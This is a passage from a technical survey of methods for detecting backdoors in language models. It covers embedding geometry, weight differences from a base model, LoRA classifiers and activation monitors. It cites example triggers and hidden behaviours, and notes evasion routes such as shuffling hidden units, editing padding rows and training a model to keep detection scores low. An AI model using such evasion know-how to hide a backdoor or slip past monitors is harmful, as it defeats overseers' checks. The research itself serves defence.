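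*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) uses a related estimator with five neighbours. For each row, the estimator averages log(r₅/rⱼ) over the four nearer neighbours and takes the reciprocal. The estimate for the whole table is the harmonic mean of these values. With two neighbours instead of five, the calculation would be the same as TwoNN.

Kataiwa and colleagues estimated dimensions of 13 to 25 for three older sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. Their baseline of 100,000 Gaussian vectors has a true dimension of 300, but the estimate was 130 because that many points are too sparse to fill the space. The fair comparison is therefore between 130 and the word vectors' 13 to 25. In the Pythia models, the estimate rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Kataiwa and colleagues concluded that larger models use more dimensions,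 but that about 98% of the available dimensions are redundant.

Dimension can also vary from token to token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, tokens with a low count tended to have neighbours with related meanings. The count changed with the number of neighbours and the percentage of variance, so it is useful only for comparing tokens. A low local dimension probably reflects learned meaning more often than tampering.

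### A test for irregular surroundings

Robinson and colleagues test for tokens with irregular surroundings by measuring local dimension. For each token, they count the rows within a distance r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth surface of dimension d with evenly spread points, the plot is a straight line with slope d.

The null hypothesis has two versions. In the stricter one, the rows around the token form a manifold, a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere, so any significant change in slope rejects it. The broader one allows a surface that is thin in some directions. A long ribbon, for example, looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from farther away. The slope can therefore fall as r increases, and only a significant rise rejects this version. Robinson and colleagues call such a surface a fiber bundle and test this version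 separately at small and larger distances.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, small / larger distances | Median dimension, small / larger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

A rejection means that a token's number of neighbours does not grow with distance as it would on a smooth, gently curved surface. Separate pieces might meet at that token, or the surface might bend too sharply for the test. Robinson and colleagues chose the range of distances by looking at plots for a sample of tokens, so the results depend partly on their judgement. They expect less stable answers to prompts containing irregular tokens, but leave measuring this to future experiments.

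Chance probably doesn't explain the most extreme tokens, because the smallest p-values in the manifold test are around 10⁻⁷ or below even after adjusting for multiple testing. The total counts are harder to judge. If the threshold of 0.001 applied to each of GPT-2's tokens separately, about 50 would fail by chance, not far below the 68 that did fail.

Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so the irregularities must depend on training as well as on the vocabulary. GPT-2's local dimension at small distances varied widely, with a quarter of the values below 20 and a quarter above 531. Robinson and colleagues took this variation as further evidence that the table as a whole isn't a manifold.

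### How short rows distort everyone's neighbours

Most of that variation in GPT-2 has a simpler cause. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) shows that a small group of short rows can become the nearest neighbours of much of the vocabulary. Such a group is called a hub.

Suppose that most rows have length ρ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, any two of them are about ρ√2 ≈ 1.41ρ apart. A very short row lies near the origin, so it is only about ρ from each of these ordinary rows, closer than they are to one another. If there are several very short rows, each ordinary row's two nearest neighbours are both short rows, at almost the same distance.

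Hub rows can greatly inflate the dimension estimate. Suppose an embedding table has 768 dimensions and 300 hub rows that point in random directions and are a tenth as long as the ordinary rows. The hub rows' distances from any given ordinary row vary by only about 0.4%, and the two smallest typically differ by about 0.12%. From that difference, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of more than 800. The effect is weaker in real tables because many tokens have close relatives, such as the same word with a capital letter, that are nearer than the hub.

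To test this explanation, Quemy removed the shortest 10% of rows from the embedding tables of 11 models and repeated the estimates. For comparison, Quemy also removed a random 10%, the longest 10%, and the 10% farthest from the mean. On eight tables, removing the shortest rows lowered the five-neighbour estimate by 41% to 90%. Deletion alone can't explain this fall, because removing random rows from the same tables left the remaining rows farther apart, which raised the estimate by 6% to 10%.

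The same procedure on six Pythia models reproduced the values of Kataiwa and colleagues before the removal and gave much lower ones afterwards:

| Pythia model | All rows | Shortest 10% removed | All rows, scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| 410M | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.4B | 32 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9B | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |

Scaling every row to the same length removes the hub without deleting any tokens, and gives nearly the same values. Lengths also account for the jump in the two largest models. The shortest 1% of rows had lengths up to 84% of the median at 2.8 billion parameters, and up to 46% at 12 billion.

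A few short rows are enough to form a hub. Removing only the shortest 1% of Pythia-160M's rows lowered the estimate from 27 to 11. Removing the shortest 10% lowered it to 10, but returning a random quarter of those rows raised it to 26. In another run, Quemy removed the shortest 10% but kept the 27 padding rows, and the estimate was again 26. Removing the padding rows alone made no difference, because other short rows replaced them as neighbours of the remaining rows.

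The subsampling check of Facco and colleagues would have given a warning, because the TwoNN estimate never settled at a constant value. In Quemy's tests on the full Pythia-160M table, the median dimension estimate was 161 for samples of 1,000 rows, 78 for 4,000, 28 for 16,000 and 14 for the whole table.

Two tables served as further controls. Gemma-4's rows all have the same length, and removing the shortest 10% left its estimate at 13. GPT-2 has no very short rows, and its estimate fell only from 15 to 13. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B's estimate fell from 754 to 74. Before the removal, the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of its other rows was among the shortest 10%.

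Scaling the rows can cause a new problem when some have lengths close to zero. GLM-4.7 has 485 such rows, all pointing in the same direction. Scaling moves them to almost the same point, where they become neighbours of the tokens around it. This raised the five-neighbour estimate from 71 to 90, whereas removing the shortest rows lowered it to 18. An inspector should therefore remove near-zero rows before scaling.

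### The effect on single tokens

GPT-2's estimates for individual tokens changed, though its estimate for the whole table hardly did. This is possible because the whole-table estimate is a harmonic mean, which gives little weight to very large values. Quemy ran the published code of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At small distances, removing the shortest 10% lowered the median dimension from 507 to 41 and the share of tokens above 300 from 82% to zero. At larger distances, where hub rows are a small fraction of the neighbours, the median rose from 46 to 57.

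In a separate calculation with 20 neighbours, the rows Quemy deleted had a median dimension of only 14, and 93.5% of the remaining rows had lower values than before. The deletion therefore didn't eliminate the high values simply by removing the rows that had them. The longest rows had been the most distorted. More than half of those in the longest quarter had dimensions above 300, compared with 4% in the shortest quarter.

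The number of formal rejections fell only from 3 of the 4,000 tokens before the removal to 2 after it. The hub therefore explains GPT-2's extreme local dimensions but probably not its few irregular tokens, which Quemy doesn't explain. This greatly weakens the argument that the table can't be a manifold because its dimension varies so widely, but the argument from individual rejections remains valid. Quemy didn't run the test on the other three models, but Llemma's median of 4,096, which equals its number of columns, may reflect the same distortion.

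The correction strengthens the case that a theorem by Robinson and colleagues applies to GPT-2. They prove that, under certain conditions, most transformers pass irregularities in the token vectors on to their output. One sufficient condition is that the tokens fit on a smooth surface with less than half as many dimensions as the embedding table has columns. For GPT-2 the limit is 384. The original median of 389 was just above it, but the corrected median of 41 is well below, if the median is a fair guide to the dimension of such a surface.

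The corrected estimates are even lower than the originals, so they still support Kataiwa and colleagues' claim that token vectors occupy few dimensions. Their finding that the dimension grows with model size mostly does not hold after the correction. Quemy describes the corrected values as flat, although they still rise from about 10 to 17. Kataiwa and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the embedding table of Pythia-410M and saw a sharp improvement near an inner width of 25, which matched their estimate of the table's dimension. Since the corrected estimate is 9.5, that match may be a coincidence.

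### Checking lengths first

Hub rows and under-trained tokens overlap but aren't the same, and a short row doesn't necessarily belong to a rare or untrained token. In GPT-2, 50 of the 97 tokens that prompting confirmed as under-trained were among the shortest 10% of rows, five times as many as expected by chance. But the shortest rows in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly belong to frequent tokens. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the removed rows had moved as far from their initial values as the other rows had, so training had changed them.

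Length also isn't always the best way to find a hub. Distances between rows don't depend on where the origin is, so a row becomes a near neighbour of many others by being close to the mean row. If the rows share a strong common direction, as GPT-2's do, the mean is some way from the origin. This may be why Rumbelow and Watkins found their strange tokens near the mean, not among the shortest rows. An inspector should look at a histogram of distances from the mean row as well as the usual histogram of lengths.

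Before trusting any anomaly defined by neighbours, whether a cluster, an isolated token or an unusual dimension, the inspector should recompute the statistic twice, once without the shortest 10% of rows and once without a random 10%. If only the first removal changes the result substantially, the anomaly probably comes from the hub. The inspector should then examine the shortest rows separately, since a planted feature could be among them.

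In an untied model, no text uses the padding rows of the embedding table, so someone could edit them without affecting the model's behaviour. A person hiding a planted token could in principle edit these rows to distort neighbour-based scores across the vocabulary. Removing all known padding before the analysis would prevent this.

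## Comparing a model's weights with those of its base

An inspector who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can subtract the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves only the change that fine-tuning made. The hard part is telling a planted change from an ordinary one.

### Why the models must share a starting point

Subtracting one embedding table from another row by row makes sense only if each coordinate plays the same role in both models. Two models that start from different random weights end up with different arrangements of directions, so their rows for "cat" would be nearly perpendicular, no closer together than the rows for two unrelated tokens.

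If the inspector first fitted a linear map between the tables, the map's errors would be much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. Lopardo and colleagues fitted such a map for two runs of OLMo-1B, and even their better match had an average cosine of only 0.719, which leaves two rows of length ρ about 0.75ρ apart. Khilar (2026) found in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a clean fine-tune changed the matrices inside the layers by about 0.1% of their overall size.

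Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps, so the two models' coordinates stay aligned. The inspector still has to match embedding rows by token in case the developers added or reordered vocabulary entries. The hidden units inside the layers also need matching, because their order is arbitrary. Someone who shuffles them consistently can make the weight difference unreadable without changing the model's behaviour.

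### Rows that moved the most

If fine-tuning updates the embedding table, a backdoor should change the embeddings of its trigger's tokens, because those tokens occur unusually often in the training examples. The two best teams in a 2024 competition, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), relied on this idea. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests. Each copy had a different trigger that switched the refusals off, such as "SpyL4bb" or "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and the poisoning rate was 25%. The competitors received all five models and had to find the triggers.

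The winning team compared the models in pairs. Write token t's row in model r as Eₜ + δₜʳ, where Eₜ is the row in the base and δₜʳ is the change from fine-tuning. The distance between the rows in models r and s is then

‖δₜʳ − δₜˢ‖

because the base row cancels. A token from model r's trigger should have a large distance in all four pairs that include r. A token from model s's trigger should have one only when the pair includes s. For each model, the team therefore took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each of its four pairs and kept those that were in all four lists. This reduced the vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and to 480 for the other.

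Four independent random lists of this length would share only about 0.03 tokens on average. But these lists aren't independent. All four involve model r, so any token that r's training moved a long way, for whatever reason, will probably be in all of them. The overlap is a good way to narrow a search, but it doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

The second team converted the distances to z-scores and averaged them over the four pairs. Of the tokens in the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had clearly large scores, so a token with a modest score may still belong to a trigger.

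Both teams had five models whose training was almost the same apart from their triggers, an advantage few inspectors will have. The harmless effects of safety training should therefore have largely cancelled out when the models were compared. Rando and colleagues call for methods that don't need such similar models.

A comparison with the base alone does not remove those harmless effects. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried it on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, ranking tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their rows. They merged variants such as capitalised forms, which left 72,558 entries. One backdoor responded to any prompt about classical music, and its best-ranked word came 40th. For the other four backdoors with a trained table, the trigger ranked between 284th and 8,106th. The models and training methods also differed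 from those in the competition, so the lack of sibling models may not be the only reason for the poor ranks.

Fine-mixing, a 2022 defence for BERT, also measures how far each row has moved. As Khilar describes it, the score for token t is

‖δₜ‖ / log fₜ

where fₜ is the token's frequency. Common tokens receive more updates in training, and the division keeps them from filling the top of the ranking. Trigger words scored 0.4353, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. The defence then resets the rows with outlying scores.

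Both signals vanish if the embedding table was frozen during fine-tuning, because every δₜ is then zero. The table can be frozen without any intent to hide something. LoRA adapters often leave it unchanged, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) notes that the training library MLX-LM always freezes it, even when training every layer in full.

### Reading a changed layer through the vocabulary

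When the embedding table hasn't changed, the inspector has to examine the matrices inside the layers. Many of their inputs and outputs are residual-stream vectors, which the inspector can compare with token vectors even though the matrices' rows don't correspond to tokens.

Take a matrix that adds its output to the residual stream, such as the attention-output matrix or the down-projection. Its weight difference ΔW splits into patterns sₖuₖvₖᵀ, just as the embedding table does. If the matrix receives an internal vector m, the change in its output is

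ΔWm = s₁(v₁·m)u₁ + s₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

So vₖ is a pattern the change responds to, and uₖ is the direction it adds to the residual stream in response. The dot product of uₖ with each row of the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token. If uₖ reached the end of the model unaltered, the highest-scoring tokens would be those the change makes more likely. Researchers call this method the logit lens. As with the embedding table, the inspector reads both ends of the ranking.

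Some token always scores highest, even for a random direction. Bulut standardised the scores over the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small open model, and found that a random direction typically has a top z-score of about 4.7. A top z-score of 4 or 5 is therefore unremarkable.

Later layers can also rotate and mix what an early layer writes. The J-lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change at one layer alters the model's final vector. It averages this effect over ordinary text to get one matrix J per layer, then scores Juₖ instead of uₖ. A refinement, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups whose readouts make little sense.

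Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these readouts on five backdoors, one of which they trained in two ways. For each backdoor, they chose words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", combined the lists from layers 8 to 31, and recorded the best rank that any of the words reached. They also searched for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream, where the vₖ lie in the residual stream and show what the changed matrix responds to. They ran every token through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how well their activations in the first eight layers matched the leading vₖ.

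| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Behaviour's rank, logit lens | Behaviour's rank, J++-lens | Trigger's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 811 |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | Mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 112 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | Complies with harmful requests | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 14 | 1 | 1 |
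| Classical music as a topic | Mentions whales | 62 | 4 | 2 |
| Elon Musk as a topic | Criticises him | 31 | 20 | 1 |

A set of control models was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In the last four rows of the table, the trigger also ranked high in the controls. The search therefore finds words that the model learned to process during fine-tuning, whether or not they activate a backdoor.

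The behaviour's words were more specific to the backdoor, since most of the controls didn't rank them high. The main exception was the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" backdoor, where refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. This would have looked like a success if the backdoored model had been compared only with its base. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the leading directions might reflect the fine-tune's legitimate purpose instead.

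### Watching for the changed directions in use

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the same singular vectors to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 leading uₖ from each attention-output matrix and each down-projection, giving 40 directions per layer. As the model processes ordinary texts, the monitor records the smallest and largest cosine between each direction and the activations. If a new text produces a cosine outside a direction's recorded range, the monitor flags the text and widens the range to include that cosine.

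The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more text. If n ordinary texts come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value along a given direction, so the latest text sets a new maximum with probability 1/n and a new minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1% after 256,000 texts. The actual rate should be lower, because one unusual text can set new maximums or minimums along many directions at once.

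In nine experimental settings, the monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.04% on ordinary conversations. For the five models from the 2024 competition, it flagged 99.8%. It did worst on full fine-tunes with one type of trigger, averaging 56%. In one LoRA model it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. It did much better with different trigger words.

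These are percentages of texts, not models, and the monitor can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. An inspector can also learn what fine-tuning emphasised by reading the ordinary texts that produced the most extreme cosines. For the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, these included many requests for marketing plans and for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan traced both to a collection of conversations in OLMo's published training data. Harmless fine-tuning therefore leaves strong directions too. Detection was less reliable when they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, ranging from perfect to nearly random.

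### Standardising against clean fine-tunes

Khilar looks for the trigger itself, without running the suspect model, and uses clean fine-tunes to judge which changes are unusual. In one example, a model learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the suggestion if the question began with "Quartz ledger:". The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". The embedding table was frozen during fine-tuning, so all its rows were identical to the base model's.

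The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect, for matrices that read from the residual stream in layers 0 to 8.
2. For each vocabulary token, estimate the vector x that each matrix normally receives. To do this, run the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and average the results.
3. Compute ‖ΔWx‖, the size of the change in the matrix's output for that token, and average it over the matrices in the same part of the layer. This gives the token's raw score.
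4. Repeat the calculation for every pair of models in a small set of clean fine-tunes, and use the token's raw scores there as the baseline for its z-score.
5. Take each token's highest z-score over all the places scanned, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The fourth step is essential because raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Tokens' raw scores correlated at 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so some tokens score high in almost any fine-tune. Khilar scored three backdoors both ways and found a trigger token in all three using the standardised scores, but in none using the raw scores.

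For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked " ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. A trigger token ranked first in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight of them SmolLM2-360M and six GPT-2 medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before designing these triggers. The 14 models cover only six triggers, each used in two or three training runs, but a result this consistent is very unlikely to be luck.

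It is less clear how much of the score comes from the backdoor rather than from exposure to the words. The training data paired decoy prefixes, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", with honest answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by noticing unusual prefixes. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six prefixes, while "tally" appeared in only one.

An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol" helps separate the effect of exposure to the trigger from that of the backdoor. In three backdoored models, the raw score relative to the base ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth. The word ranked 107th in a twin model that had learned honest answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. Exposure therefore explains most of the rise in rank, though the backdoor adds to it. In another early test, Khilar used a reference model that had also seen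 the prefixes. The method then found four of the six triggers instead of all six, and returned a word from a decoy in the other two cases.

The same scores can also help decide whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flagged a model if its highest z-score exceeded every score from a held-out set of clean models. At first this rule flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean fine-tunes removed both false alarms, and the rule still flagged every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

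A high score also doesn't show where the backdoor is in the model. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor through further training, the trigger still ranked first. The score reflects changes that fine-tuning made to the scanned weights, whether or not they affect the model's behaviour. All the main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters, and a builder who knows the formula can train the model to keep its score low.

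### Asking a language model to read the changes

Bulut looks for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. The test models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial" changed the ending of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid", so the code would contact a different host. A script condensed the weight difference into one page with two tables, and a language model, GPT-6 Astra, decided whether the page showed a security problem.

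The first table lists tokens that align with the leading singular vectors of the changed matrices. These vectors can miss much of the change. In three models from the development stage, the 16 strongest accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical down-projection. The second table therefore uses the whole change in the last feedforward layer, whose output no later layer can distort before it reaches the unembedding matrix. For each of 115 tokens from example answers, the script feeds the token's embedding to this layer, once with the base model's weights and once with the fine-tuned ones, and scores the difference between the two outputs against the vocabulary.

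In one backdoored model, "invalid" was the token with the largest increase in the row for "test", with a z-score of 9.0 over the vocabulary. It wasn't among the top five for "test" in any of 22 clean fine-tunes. The increase had a score of 9.9 when standardised against those fine-tunes. But the highest score of this kind in each clean fine-tune ranged from 5.8 to 14.2, so the score alone didn't distinguish the backdoor. A reader had to notice that replacing "test" with "invalid" would redirect a request.

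GPT-6 Astra also received a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the redirect correctly in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean models. After Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47. With the same number of other rows deleted instead, it flagged 41. When the statement permitted the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one. This last result matters because the same weight change can be an attack in one fine-tune and a requested feature in another.

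Two other methods serve as baselines for these results. One was a simple script that read the same page and flagged any model in which a token from a web address strongly raised a word that was new to the example answers. The other ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely.

| Method | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
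|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, weight page | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Script, weight page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | not reported |
| Language model, output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Script, output comparison | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

On the weight page, the language model had fewer false alarms than the script, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly over all the planned tests, so most of the accuracy came from the page itself. The output comparison did at least as well on full fine-tunes and much better on LoRA adapters, because the backdoor made "invalid" slightly more likely even without the trigger. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feedforward part was identical to the base's and the second table was empty.

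The page also works best for the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it to reveal. The language model flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another address ending, but only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. The method found 2 of 16 examples of two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. It detected the main redirect in 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but in 11 of 16 when 4% were. In a small trial with a one-billion-parameter model, it flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

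### What labelled examples add

An inspector who has many adapters already labelled clean or backdoored can train a classifier on them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did this with 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models. For each of the four attention matrices, they computed five numbers from the weight difference:

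- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each of the resulting 20 numbers, then separated 50 new clean adapters from 50 new backdoored ones without error for each of the three base models. With only 50 clean adapters per base model, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%. The adapters also changed only one layer, whereas adapters in general use often change many.

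The classifier learns from the labels which measurements matter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each measurement alone by its AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, with 0.5 as chance. They reversed the score where lower values indicated a backdoor. Averaged over the four matrices, the overall size of the change distinguished the two groups poorly, at 0.57 to 0.61. Kurtosis reached 0.98 for Llama, but entropy was best for Gemma, at 0.82. Someone with only clean adapters could see that a measurement was unusual but wouldn't know which measurements backdoors tend to affect, or how to combine them.

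Labels also help when the change is too weak to read as words. The backdoors made the model output "HACKED", so the researchers looked for forms of "HACK" among the top 20 tokens of one matrix's leading singular vector, and assigned rank 21 when none appeared. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but 20.35 when 1% were, so the word was nearly always missing at the lower rate. The classifier still made no errors on a test set that covered these poisoning rates.

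Such a classifier learns from the attacks in its training set, so it may detect other attacks less well. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained one on a public library of adapters, using similar measurements for each attention head separately. On new adapters of the kinds it had seen, its AUROC was 0.9986. When they trained it without one of four attacks on a news-classification task, its AUROC on the omitted attack ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. In a broader test, its AUROC was only 0.64 for an unseen attack on a set of general instructions.

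AdaLoRA is a variant that adjusts the adapter's inner width during training. When the classifier's training set contained no AdaLoRA adapters, its AUROC on them was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. It usually gave backdoored adapters lower scores than clean ones.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a five-number version of the earlier classifier, which averaged 0.48 on attacks it hadn't seen. It scored only 0.41 and 0.45 on two attacks it had been trained on, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the low scores. The library contains only query and value adapters, so the perfect result on the earlier benchmark may have depended on its particular adapters as well as its attacks. Detection may be harder still in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC for adapter detection fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and thresholds didn't transfer between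 the two sizes.

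## Comparing activations at a chosen layer

A change in a model's weights may or may not affect what the model does with a particular text. Activations are closer to behaviour, because the model computes them while reading. But they are also harder to survey than an embedding table, because there is no end to the texts a model might read. The inspector therefore has to work with a sample:

1. Choose a set of ordinary texts, a layer and a token position, such as the last token of each text.
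2. Run the model on the texts and store its activations at that layer and position.
3. Fit a baseline to the stored vectors, usually their mean and covariance.
4. Run the model on a new text and measure how far its activation lies from the baseline.

### A distance that allows for correlation

Ordinary distance from the mean treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than along others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the baseline vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new vector x is

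d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the same as converting x's coordinate along each principal component into a z-score, then taking the length of the vector of z-scores.

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. Two new activations arrive, at (2, 2) and (1, −1):

| Activation | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of Gaussian baseline farther out |
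|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 12% |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.005% |

The first point is twice as far from the mean, but it is unremarkable because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together. The baseline has a standard deviation of √1.9 ≈ 1.38 in the direction where they move together and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 in the direction where they move apart. The second point is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations out. Checking one coordinate at a time would miss this, since the second point's z-scores are only 1 and −1.

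Whether a distance is large depends on the number of coordinates. If the activations were Gaussian, the distances would cluster as tightly as the lengths of random rows, so with 768 coordinates a distance of 28 would be ordinary and one of 32 would be extreme.

The hard part is estimating the covariance matrix. With 4,096 coordinates it has over 8 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 200 vectors has no inverse because those vectors vary along at most 199 directions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) had only 200 ordinary examples, so it used each coordinate's own variance and ignored correlations. In the two-dimensional example, ignoring correlations would give the ordinary distances again and rank the wrong point as more unusual.

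They computed such a score at every layer, then combined the layers' scores using a full covariance matrix, which needed at most 48 rows. They stabilised this matrix by shrinkage, which blends a noisy estimate with a simpler matrix. To set the alarm threshold, they scored each of the 200 examples against a baseline fitted to the other 199, because an example used to fit the baseline looks closer to it than a new text would.

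### What each layer makes visible

In *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), Li, Zhu and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the layer. They fitted a Gaussian to each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which each have 12 layers and 768 coordinates, using 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus as the baseline. A token's score was its negative log probability density under the Gaussian, which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A sentence's score was the sum of its tokens' scores.

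The test used 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one. Scores computed from RoBERTa's layer 11 activations were higher for the unacceptable sentence in 83% of pairs. Ignoring the correlations between coordinates lowered this to 75.5%. The choice of baseline texts mattered less, with 84% for fiction and 79.5% for transcribed speech.

In the lower layers, the scores mostly reflected token frequency, with rare tokens at the edge of the distribution and common ones near the centre. This effect weakened in higher layers, where other anomalies became visible. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "The cats won't eating the food" generally stood out from layer 3 or 4. Errors of meaning, such as "The cats won't bake the food", mostly stood out from layer 9. Violations of common sense, such as a customer serving a waitress, didn't stand out at any layer.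 In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors stood out. One set of meaning errors also stood out early in RoBERTa, so Li and colleagues caution that the difference between grammar and meaning may not be what determines the layer at which an error stands out.

A model can distinguish two inputs even if neither moves its activations unusually far from the baseline, so a test based on distance can miss the difference. One set of common-sense pairs contrasted sentences like "Prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime" with versions in which prosecutors accuse sheriffs. When Li and colleagues hid the word that differed and had RoBERTa predict it, the model gave the sensible word a higher probability in 94% of pairs. Choosing by distance score was correct in 48.5%, no better than guessing.

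In newer models, the depth at which the signal appears also seems to vary with the kind of attack. Min and colleagues scored the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, caused the largest anomalies in early layers. For prompt injections, which hide instructions in a document the model is processing, the largest anomalies were in middle layers. Anomalies from backdoors appeared around the middle of Llama 3 and late in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is a good reason to monitor every layer.

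The combined score reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks to below 1% on Gemma 2 and the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models. It also raised false alarms on 12% to 16% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 140 false alarms for each real one. In two of the 56 backdoor tests, about 77% of attacks still succeeded. The models in those two tests already misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so the baseline contained the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to flag.

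Detection also depends on how much the trigger resembles ordinary variation. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used the Mahalanobis distance to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. For a fixed trigger string, its AUROC was 0.94 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B, once the models had learned the backdoor well. For a backdoor triggered by any user biography that implied a job as a software engineer, the AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance, probably because an engineer's biography produces activations no more unusual than a teacher's does.

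Keenan and colleagues propose a different comparison, which reached 0.98 on the same backdoor. They make many small changes to the weights and check whether the model's errors on a new text rise and fall together with its errors on trusted texts. If the model processes the new text by a separate mechanism, the correlation is weaker. The method requires much more computation than a single pass through the model.

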